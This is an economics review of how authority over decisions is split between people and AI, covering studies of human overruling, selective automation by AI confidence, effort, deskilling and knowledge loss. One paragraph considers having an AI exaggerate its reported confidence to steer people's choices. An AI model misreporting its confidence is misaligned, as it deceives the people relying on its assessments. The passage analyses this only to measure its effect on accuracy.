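People who overrule an AI produce data that can improve it. Agrawal and colleagues observe in their 2018 paper that when a person steps in because of a hidden problem, the AI's developers gain an example of when such problems arise. If corrections make reliability cheaper, a firm with a human in charge should choose a more reliable AI. But in the earlier worked example, the firm gives the AI the final say once reliability is cheap enough. The manager's corrections would then have helped to shift authority to the AI, and the manager would stop producing them.

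Agrawal and colleagues point out that staff who foresee this have a reason to sabotage the training, that rare events provide too few examples to learn from, and that privacy can keep the necessary data out of reach. The number of examples also shrinks as the AI improves, because fewer errors are left to correct.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a related problem for a whole community. People who work through their own problems also add to a stock of general knowledge that others use, but they aren't rewarded for this. More accurate personal advice from an AI helps each person now but reduces the effort that maintains the shared stock. Welfare can therefore be highest when the AI is less accurate than it could be. If people cut their effort sharply in response to more accurate advice, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge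 eventually disappears. A single firm has little reason to limit accuracy to prevent this, because most of the loss falls on others.

A human veto can also hide how the AI would have done alone. *Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) models a physician who uses a machine's advice to decide whether to order a biopsy, and who learns whether the machine was right only after ordering one. Hiring managers have the same difficulty with applicants they never interview.

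Suppose 30% of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and a manager is trying to work out whether the AI screening them is right 90% or 80% of the time. It is right 90% of the time. The manager interviews everyone the AI recommends, and finds 270 correct recommendations and 70 mistaken ones. Each correct recommendation multiplies the odds that the AI is 90% reliable by 1.125, and each mistaken one halves them. The 70 mistakes lower the odds more than the 270 correct recommendations raise them, so the manager loses confidence in a good AI. The AI also correctly rejected 630 unsuitable applicants, but nobody checks them, so they don't raise the manager's estimate.

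The formulas in de Véricourt and Gurkan's proofs imply that, with these accuracies, a manager who sometimes overrules the AI never settles on the truth about which of them is better if fewer than about 40% of applicants are suitable. The manager's trust in the AI falls until they rely on their own judgment again, recovers as they compare the AI's verdicts with the interviews, and then falls again. If the AI were worse than the manager and more than about 60% of applicants were suitable, the manager might become convinced that the AI was better.

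In the model, the manager learns the truth by always acting on their own judgment first and checking the AI's verdict afterwards. A firm could approximate this by having managers sort a sample of applications before they see the AI's recommendations. Without such a test, the firm may refuse to pay for a better AI because its managers can't tell that it is better.

### Developers and deployers

The developer of a general-purpose model sells it both to firms that put a person in charge and to firms that let it act alone. Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 chapter contains a formula in which one AI serves both purposes:

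V = aM + jλM + uS

Here a is the share of situations that the firm automates, j is the share in which a person applies judgment to the AI's prediction, and u is the share that the AI can't predict. M is the value of a well-judged decision, λ is the share of that value that remains after the person has thought, and S is the value of the safe option. The formula describes a single decision-maker, but a developer's revenue adds up in much the same way across customers.

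One customer's choice of who decides therefore hardly affects the developer's budget. In the worked example, at a reliability of 0.8, a further improvement is worth 0.82 per unit to a firm with the AI in charge and 0.675 to one with a manager in charge. If one of a developer's 1,000 equal customers puts a manager in charge instead of the AI, the total value of the improvement falls by less than 0.02%. If half do, it falls by about 9%. But a law requiring human authority across an industry could affect the developer's spending, and so could the habits of recruiters if the developer sold only screening tools.

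The deployer, the firm that puts the model to use, has a separate budget for testing it on local records, integrating it with other systems and monitoring its results. The firm's choice of who decides matters much more for this budget. For example, the manager who is right 80% of the time wants a 5-point advantage before following the model. If the model is 80% accurate when the firm receives it and the firm's work can add 4 points, the manager still won't follow it, so the work gains nothing. If the developer's next version starts at 82%, the same work raises it to 86%, the manager follows it, and the firm gains 6 points. If a later version starts at 90%, the manager would follow it anyway, so the work gains 4 points. The developer's progress can therefore raise the return on the deployer's spending before lowering it.

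When a person is in charge, testing can also show the manager that the AI deserves to be followed. If a firm buys the most reliable model available but never tests it on its own applicants, its manager may ignore the AI even if it is good, or trust it even if it is bad.

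## The case for dividing authority case by case

Selective automation sends people only the cases on which the AI is unsure, whereas the positions so far give one party the final say over every decision. AI authority in the model of Athey and colleagues is a crude form of selective automation, because their AI either has the right answer or has none. A real AI is more confident about some applications than others, so the firm has to choose how confident the AI must be to decide alone.

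Suppose an AI correctly judges 95% of one half of the applications a firm receives and 65% of the other half, and its stated confidence matches those rates. A manager correctly judges 80% of each half. Either one alone would get 80% right overall. If the AI decides the half on which it is more confident and the manager decides the rest, the firm gets 87.5% right.

Splitting the work also changes which improvements are worth paying for. Raising the AI's accuracy from 65% to 75% on the uncertain half adds 5 points to overall accuracy at a firm that lets the AI decide everything, but nothing at a firm that splits the work, because the manager still does better on those applications. Raising it from 95% to 97% on the confident half adds one point at both firms.

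A manager who saw the AI's confidence and used it well would follow the AI on one half of the cases and ignore it on the other, producing the same division without a rule. The argument for imposing the division depends on evidence that people don't do this.

### What people do with the right to overrule

In early 2016, the inspections department of a large American city tried two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) identifies the city as Boston. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other, a machine-learning model, also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors ranked the restaurants they meant to visit, and the city then gave each inspector a list that mixed these picks with the algorithms' picks in random order. The city asked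 inspectors to work down the list but let them decide which restaurants to inspect.

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary draft, reports that restaurants only the inspectors had ranked highly had an average of 6.8 violations, weighted by severity. Those only an algorithm had ranked highly had about five more. The sophisticated algorithm did no better than the simple average, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about four violations in either direction.

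Inspectors favored their own picks. They visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of the sophisticated algorithm's picks and 29% of the simple one's. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, with the same number of visits, inspectors would have found about 10% more violations by following the order of the list and about 40% more by going to all the algorithms' picks first. Both estimates rest on the untested assumption that the restaurants nobody visited were as dirty as the ones inspectors did visit.

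Inspectors said they passed over the algorithm's picks to save travel time, but the restaurant they went to next was often farther away than a pick they had not yet visited. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that inspectors were targeting more overdue inspections or more dangerous violations. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because the city had told inspectors only that its data team had added some restaurants. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), concludes that inspectors overruled the recommendations partly to serve other objectives, but without improving outcomes. A department in this position has little reason to pay for a better algorithm, since better picks help only at the restaurants that inspectors agree to visit.

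The same pattern appears in the hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li. Job tests lengthened the time that new hires stayed by about 15%, but managers who overruled the tests made worse hires. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of American bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A court that could identify those judges might let them overrule the algorithm and require the rest to follow it.

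People also follow recommendations for reasons other than accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases, probably because a recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant later commits a violent crime.

These studies are too old to be good evidence about current AI. The inspection pilot took place in 2016, and the job tests are even older. The studies are still useful as evidence about how people treat advice, if people treat advice from a much better AI in roughly the same way.

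### Radiologists with a better AI than themselves

An experiment with radiologists helps explain why people fail to benefit from good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an algorithm published in 2019. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with accuracy measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

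Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to it, but on average the estimates became no more accurate. They improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, made the radiologists more accurate.

Two mistakes explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they double counted information from the X-ray that the AI had also used. Only the double counting can explain why they sometimes did worse with the AI. When the AI's estimate of the chance of disease was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates, although the combined evidence should have led them to lower them.

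The best division of the work therefore assigned few cases to radiologists assisted by AI. For one common finding, if a radiologist's reading costs about $10 and missing the disease costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should read more cases, up to 51% of the total, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists assisted by AI.

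Firms could try to correct the mistakes instead of working around them. Moehring, interviewed in Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), suggests training people to reason about probabilities or building AIs that look for what people miss. Such an AI would leave people less evidence to count twice. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, it might help the team even if it were slightly less accurate alone. This is a reason to accept lower reliability, separate from keeping people alert.

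### A curve for deciding who decides

Agarwal and colleagues turn the question of who should decide into something a firm can measure. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an AI gives a probability x that a statement is true, and this probability is calibrated. They define V(x) as the chance that a person who has seen x goes on to classify the statement correctly. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The accuracy of each arrangement is then an average over all the statements:

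AI authority: average of max(x, 1 − x)

Human authority: average of V(x)

Selective automation: average of whichever is larger, V(x) or max(x, 1 − x)

If people combined the evidence correctly, they would never do worse than the AI alone, because they could always follow it. V(x) would then never fall below max(x, 1 − x), and a firm interested only in accuracy would never need to automate a decision. Where V(x) does fall below that level, people are giving the AI too little weight.

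To estimate the curve, they ran an online experiment in July 2024 in which 1,501 people each checked 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. Participants saw the assessment of GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time and had no internet access. Participants could look things up, and reported doing so for 64% of the statements. Each correct answer earned them 35 cents, and accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning a further $20.

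Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. The averages hide large differences between kinds of statement.

| AI's stated chance that the statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

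People add 12 points where the AI is no better than a coin toss, but they subtract 2 or 3 points when its figure is 24% or 81%. The AI should therefore decide when its figure is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide in between. The estimated curve is smooth, without the sudden jump that would appear if everyone began to follow the AI at the same level of confidence.

### Five arrangements compared

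The curve also predicts how well people will do under arrangements nobody has tried. Agarwal and colleagues tested these predictions in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, each of whom checked eight statements under each of five arrangements. In the table, human time is an average over all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
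|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

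The predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working unaided, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people. The 73.5% in the table is the score from July, when people worked under the same arrangement.

Selective automation raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with letting people decide everything with the AI's help, and it used less than half the human time. It also beat full automation by 1.6 points, so human decisions improved accuracy. Showing people the AI's assessment of the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, because the assessment contains little useful information when the AI is unsure.

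Agarwal and colleagues tried statistically combining people's own probabilities with the AI's, but their best formula reached 75.3%, barely more than selective automation. They also tried dividing cases between people and the AI differently for different groups, such as people who worked harder or did better on early statements. The predicted gains were at most half a percentage point, so they found no strong counterpart to the bail study's contrast between good and bad overrulers.

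### Too much confidence in oneself

The fact-checkers gave the AI too little influence for a different reason than the radiologists did. A simple formula for how people combine evidence shows the difference:

odds that the statement is true = (AI's odds)^b × (own odds)^c

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate b = 0.8 and c = 1.6 for the fact-checkers. The radiologists' weights were 0.26 and 0.88.

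Suppose the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 80%, while a person's own evidence justifies 30%. The AI's odds are 4 to 1 and the person's are 3 to 7. Multiplying them gives odds of 12 to 7, or a 63% chance, so the person should side with the AI. The fact-checkers' weights would give 44% and the radiologists' weights 40%, so both groups would overrule the AI. The fact-checkers would do so because they overrate their own evidence, and the radiologists because they underrate the AI's.

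Correcting only the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2. Correcting only their neglect of the AI would add 0.1. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, publishing an AI's track record might help a firm of radiologists but do little for a firm of casual fact-checkers, who need to learn how often they themselves are wrong. But a reanalysis by Martin (2026), which the radiology study cites, found that radiologists who better judged their own accuracy gained more from the AI, so self-knowledge seems to matter for professionals too.

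### Why people should see the full assessment

A firm that wants to keep people working could make the information the AI gives them less informative instead of limiting the AI itself. Whether this helps depends on the shape of V.

Suppose an AI assesses 100 statements, half with a 33% chance of being true and half with an 81% chance. People who see these figures classify 67% of one half correctly and 79% of the other, or 73% overall. If the AI reported only the 57% average for every statement, people would classify 64% correctly, which is 9 percentage points lower.

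The loss arises because V is convex, meaning that the average of its values at any two points is at least as high as its value midway between them. If the whole curve is convex, merging cases can never raise accuracy, so people should see the exact assessment of every case they decide. The estimated curve is close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. People who saw only three levels of the assessment did not do measurably worse than people who saw the exact figure.

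The argument for blunting relies on people making less effort when the AI seems sure. The fact-checkers did this, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's figure was 50%. But V already includes this effect, since it measures how often people are right after adjusting their effort. The curve didn't bend downwards anywhere, as it would have if effort had dropped enough.

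Agarwal and colleagues also estimate directly that showing people the AI's assessments reduced their effort by roughly a tenth, much less than Dell'Acqua found among recruiters. The accuracy of people's own evidence fell by 0.1 points on average, but by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false. People reduced their effort mainly where the AI was likely to be right, and the reduction did little harm there.

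This is the most direct evidence so far against holding back an AI to protect human effort, but it has two weaknesses. The participants earned money for correct answers, whereas the manager in the model draws a fixed wage. The experiment also measured how effort responds to the AI's confidence in a single case. An employee who has worked with an excellent AI for a year might stop checking even the cases it flags as uncertain, and an experiment lasting less than an hour would not detect that.

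The curve can also differ in other settings. For the radiologists, hiding uncertain predictions was better than showing them. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), whose experiment Agarwal and colleagues discuss, found that a plain recommendation worked better than an exact probability when the AI already had all the information people had. Letting the AI decide would have worked better still in that situation.

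A firm could also have the AI exaggerate, for example by reporting certainty whenever its actual confidence was above 75%. If people took the reports at face value, their accuracy would reach an estimated 74.7%, nearly as high as under selective automation. Once they learned what the reports meant, it would drop to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% achieved with honest reports.

### What a better AI is worth under each arrangement

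The same curve shows how the value of reliability depends on who decides. In the example of the 100 statements, upgrading from an AI that gives every statement 57% to one that can tell the two halves apart raises accuracy from 57% to 74% if the AI decides, a gain of 17 points. If people decide, accuracy rises from 64% to 73%, a gain of 9 points. Under selective automation, it rises from 64% to 74%, a gain of 10 points.

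A different upgrade reverses the order, making reliability worth most to a firm that divides authority case by case and least to one that gives it all to the AI. Suppose the old AI gives every statement in a group a 69% chance of being true, and a better AI splits the group into equal halves at 57% and 81%. If the AI decides alone, the firm gains nothing, because both versions call all of these statements true. If people decide, the gain is about 2.5 points, because they now know which half needs their attention. Selective automation gains about 3.5 points, because the AI also decides the 81% half itself, where people would sometimes have overruled it.

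As an example of a realistic upgrade, Agarwal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a web-search-enabled GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's frontier models in mid-2026. They ran both models on the same 5,000 statements and used the 2024 curve to predict how people would respond.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% | 13.1 points |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% | 8.9 points |
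| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% | 11.0 points |

If each correct decision is worth $100, the upgrade is worth $13,100 per 1,000 decisions to a firm that lets the AI decide and $8,900, about a third less, to one that leaves people in charge. The upgrade is worth less under human authority mainly because people overrule the better AI too often. They would need more confidence in the AI relative to themselves, which extra effort wouldn't give them. Still, $8,900 is a large gain, which supports the view that a firm with people in charge should want a good AI too.

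Moving from GPT-4o to Sol improves selective automation less than full automation only because selective automation was already doing better with GPT-4o. The share of statements left to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and selective automation's lead over full automation shrinks from more than 2 points to less than half a point. Most of the statements still left to people lie near the edges of the range between 33% and 69%, where people are barely better than the AI. People have to check about 20 statements to get one extra correct answer with GPT-4o, and 35 to 40 with Sol. At around 45 seconds a statement, each extra correct answer with Sol takes nearly half an hour of work, so a firm might reasonably automate everything.

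Sol is probably more accurate than these figures suggest. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%.

The prediction also assumes that people would treat a 90% from Sol as they treated a 90% from GPT-4o. They might give more weight to a model with a better reputation, which would narrow the gap between human and AI authority. They might also stop looking things up, which would remove what they still contribute on the uncertain cases.

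### Where the line is hard to draw

Selective automation works only if a firm can trust the AI's confidence. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were not calibrated, so the experimenters corrected them against the known answers. A firm can do the same if it has past cases with known outcomes, but it has to repeat the correction when the cases change. Hiring makes this difficult, because a firm seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done. It could send a random sample of the AI's confident rejections to a manager, though this would take up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

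The experiment also covers only yes-or-no questions. Choosing one person from a shortlist is harder to fit into this form than deciding whether each applicant deserves an interview. Agarwal and colleagues show that the method extends in principle to more than two answers, but the firm then has to estimate a more complicated function from its data.

The fact-checkers were members of the public, the statements were politically neutral, and everyone wanted the right answer. A hiring manager with a favorite candidate has other aims. The method can partly handle this, because the firm can define V as whatever it values and can measure. The method would then keep the manager from deciding the cases where the manager's taste does the most damage. But managers who understood the rule might decide their remaining cases differently, and the 2024 curve doesn't measure that effect.

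Things other than accuracy may also matter. A department that inspects only the restaurants where an algorithm predicts violations may stop deterring violations at the others, and restaurants may learn to game the predictions. Job applicants may care whether a person or an algorithm decides, however accurate the decision is. Such concerns can give a firm or a legislature good reason to leave every decision to a person.

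The effect of human authority on accuracy depends on the AI. When people made the final decision after seeing GPT-4o's assessments, they were 0.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same arrangement is predicted to be 3.4 points less accurate than the AI alone, or 34 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. Unless people learn to overrule AIs less often, this loss of accuracy will keep growing as the AIs improve.

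## How much people slacken when the AI improves

Limiting an AI's quality to keep people working hard is worthwhile only if they slacken a lot when it improves. Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers reduced their effort by roughly a tenth when they could see an AI's assessments, but that figure compares having an AI with having none. A firm considering an upgrade needs to know how much effort changes when a better AI replaces a worse one, and very few experiments have varied the AI's quality.

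### Recruiters with better and worse AIs

The closest test is an experiment by Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each at their usual rates, which averaged about $40. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answer in every case. Recruiters also earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

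One group worked without an AI. The other three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate it was. Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, and learned each time whether they had been right. The results cover the last 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

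The table adds the paper's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without an AI. Clicks are the number of times a recruiter opened a part of the application. The 10-point score also reflects recruiters' confidence, so it rewards being sure when right and unsure when wrong.

| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Right decisions | 10-point score | AI's advice followed |
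|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 | – |
| About 75% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% |
| About 85% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% |
| Always right | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a highly statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in clicks or in correct decisions (p = 0.52 for correct decisions). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on the 10-point score, but that difference is borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after also adjusting for recruiters' experience and early accuracy).

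The effort figures don't quite fit the model of Athey and colleagues, in which people work hardest with no AI and less as it improves. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with none, while the weaker AI made people slower. Recruiters with the weaker AI opened about as many parts of each application as the others, so they may have spent the extra time deciding whether to trust a doubtful recommendation. The extra time shrank from 12.5 seconds over the first 16 of these applications to 7.8 over the last 16, so it might shrink further in a permanent job.

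### Why joint accuracy can fall and then rise

Dell'Acqua also offers a model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees the AI's signal and can either follow it or spend effort to find out the truth for certain. The recruiter checks only when the signal leaves enough doubt. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they check everything, or with a perfect AI, because its signal is always right. Any AI in between leads to some mistakes, so joint accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves.

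The dip need not be deep. Suppose half the applicants are good and checking costs a fifth of what a right decision is worth. The model's formulas then give these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 65% | 98.5% |
| 75% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 95.9% |
| 95% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

Improving the AI from 75% to 85% accurate makes almost no difference here. If checking costs two-fifths of the value instead, the dip moves to weaker AIs, and the same improvement raises joint accuracy from 84% to 89%.

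The U-shape assumes that a recruiter who checks is always right. Dell'Acqua notes that if checking is imperfect, the curve looks more like a J, ending higher than it starts. In his experiment, recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, less often than either AI. When people are less accurate than the AI, getting them to rely more on their own judgment may not help.

### Collins's criticism

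Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compares the recruiters' accuracy with that of the AIs they used. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time. Recruiters using the weaker AI were right about 75% of the time, no more often than that AI would have been alone. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

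A calculation from the averages supports him. Out of 100 recommendations from the better AI, 85 were right and 15 wrong. Recruiters overruled about 26 and ended up with 74 right decisions, so they must have overruled about 18 right recommendations and only 8 wrong ones. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe, so these figures are only a rough guide.

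Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers. If so, a firm could keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly. He expects a repeat of the experiment to confirm the finding about time, but not the one about accuracy.

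People seem to respond weakly to an AI's accuracy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively, to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Someone who expected the success rate they had seen and cared only about average winnings would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents rather than 20, though participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, not how carefully people checked it.

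Dell'Acqua's evidence that a weaker AI makes people take longer is much firmer than his evidence that it improves decisions. Going by the reported p-value, recruiters with the weaker AI could have been anywhere from about 4 points more accurate to 2 points less accurate than those with the better one. A firm that is free to automate should let the better AI decide and get 85% of decisions right. A firm that has to keep recruiters in charge would still save about three hours of their time per 1,000 applications with the better AI, worth about $130 at the average rate, and their decisions would be about as good. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* notes that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend using worse AIs, and suggests designs that engage people, such as showing when the AI is uncertain about borderline cases.

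### Tennis umpires under electronic review

People may respond differently when a machine exposes their mistakes in public. From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, settle it on a screen in front of the crowd. Officials still made the first call unaided. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' first calls in 589 matches with this review and 109 without it. Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed in both sets of matches, and its quality did not vary.

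Almog and colleagues found no sign overall that officials' first calls became less accurate under Hawk-Eye review, as they would have if officials had relied on it to catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was about 14% without review and 1.1 percentage points lower with it, a difference within the margin of error.

But the officials did change which mistakes they made. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, and for balls just inside it, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. Officials apparently came to avoid mistaken "out" calls because those caused them more trouble. A mistaken "out" call stops play, so after a reversal the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. On serves within 20 mm of the line, where judging is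 hardest, the officials' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments with matches both before and after its introduction, the shift towards "in" calls was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

The paper estimates that if officials had gone on calling as before, review would have removed 3.7 errors per 100 close calls. With the calls they actually made, it removed 4.9. If all errors matter equally, a tournament could therefore justify spending about a third more on review. But if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the change in behavior makes the system less valuable.

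A firm that checks its managers' decisions could see a similar shift. If it learns of bad hires but never of good applicants it rejected, managers have a reason to reject more people.

### Checking the output of language models

Newer experiments show that people often miss a language model's errors, but few test how this changes as the model improves. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and a wrong one to others. People with the chatbot were 25 points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

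Shaw and Nave varied whether individual answers were right, but did not compare a more reliable chatbot with a less reliable one. But if people catch only a fifth of an AI's errors, little is lost when they check less because the AI has improved. Suppose an AI improves from 80% to 90% accuracy and people who used to catch a fifth of its errors stop checking altogether. Uncaught errors still fall from 16 to 10 per 100 decisions.

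A bad AI doesn't necessarily keep people alert either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment whose researchers chose a model because it was usually wrong on their questions. Participants got 27% right without the AI and 9% with it. The experiment compared this one model with no AI. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, however, knew that their AI was mediocre. A firm that relies on a weak AI to keep people careful would probably have to tell them it is weak.

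*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found no measurable harm from advice on 122 questions where a model had low confidence, the kind that selective automation would send to people. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong. The experiment used the same model throughout, so it did not test whether people slacken as the AI improves.

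How well people catch errors also depends on what they see. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways to help people verify AI answers and found that explanations from a language model were associated with poorer error detection. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an AI agent's work. With the display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. Neither experiment varied the AI's quality.

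A better AI's errors may also be harder to catch, even if people try just as hard, because the errors are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often a target appeared among images that people had to label. The rarer the target, the more often people missed it. In one version of the task, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one. An AI that is right 90% of the time also errs in 10% of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, argues that the burden of checking can therefore grow as an AI becomes more accurate.

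### Loss of skill

People who have slackened can start paying attention again, but they may need months to recover a skill they have lost. The best evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence of such a decline and warns that a change in the patients or the season could also explain this one.

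A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
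| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results afterwards were about the same as before they had it, so they had neither lost nor gained skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of up to about five points, so the Norwegian results don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

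Learning with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better than those who trained without it. The study used past records from only six doctors, so other differences between them could explain the result.

All three studies compare having an AI with not having one, so they don't show whether a less accurate AI would preserve skill better than a more accurate one. If skill fades, selective automation becomes less attractive over time, because the firm still needs its people for the hardest cases.

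### When people stop learning for one another

A firm that measures only its own staff will overlook losses outside the firm. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, an AI's advice on particular cases discourages the learning that maintains a community's general knowledge. The advice can't make up for that loss, because it is of little use without general knowledge. For example, a recruiter needs some general understanding of what makes people succeed in the job to use an applicant's history.

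As the AI's advice approaches perfection, further improvements help less, while losing general knowledge does more harm the less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, long-run welfare therefore rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

This happens even if people adjust their effort only moderately. General knowledge can disappear altogether while the AI is still imperfect only if effort falls by more than 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%. With the quadratic cost of effort in the hiring example, effort would fall by only 1%, so general knowledge would shrink but not disappear.

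The best accuracy for society can therefore be lower than what is technically possible, even if the AI's errors harm only the person who uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add noise to an AI's advice to keep its accuracy at the best level. If general knowledge had already declined too far, the regulator would first withhold the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge.

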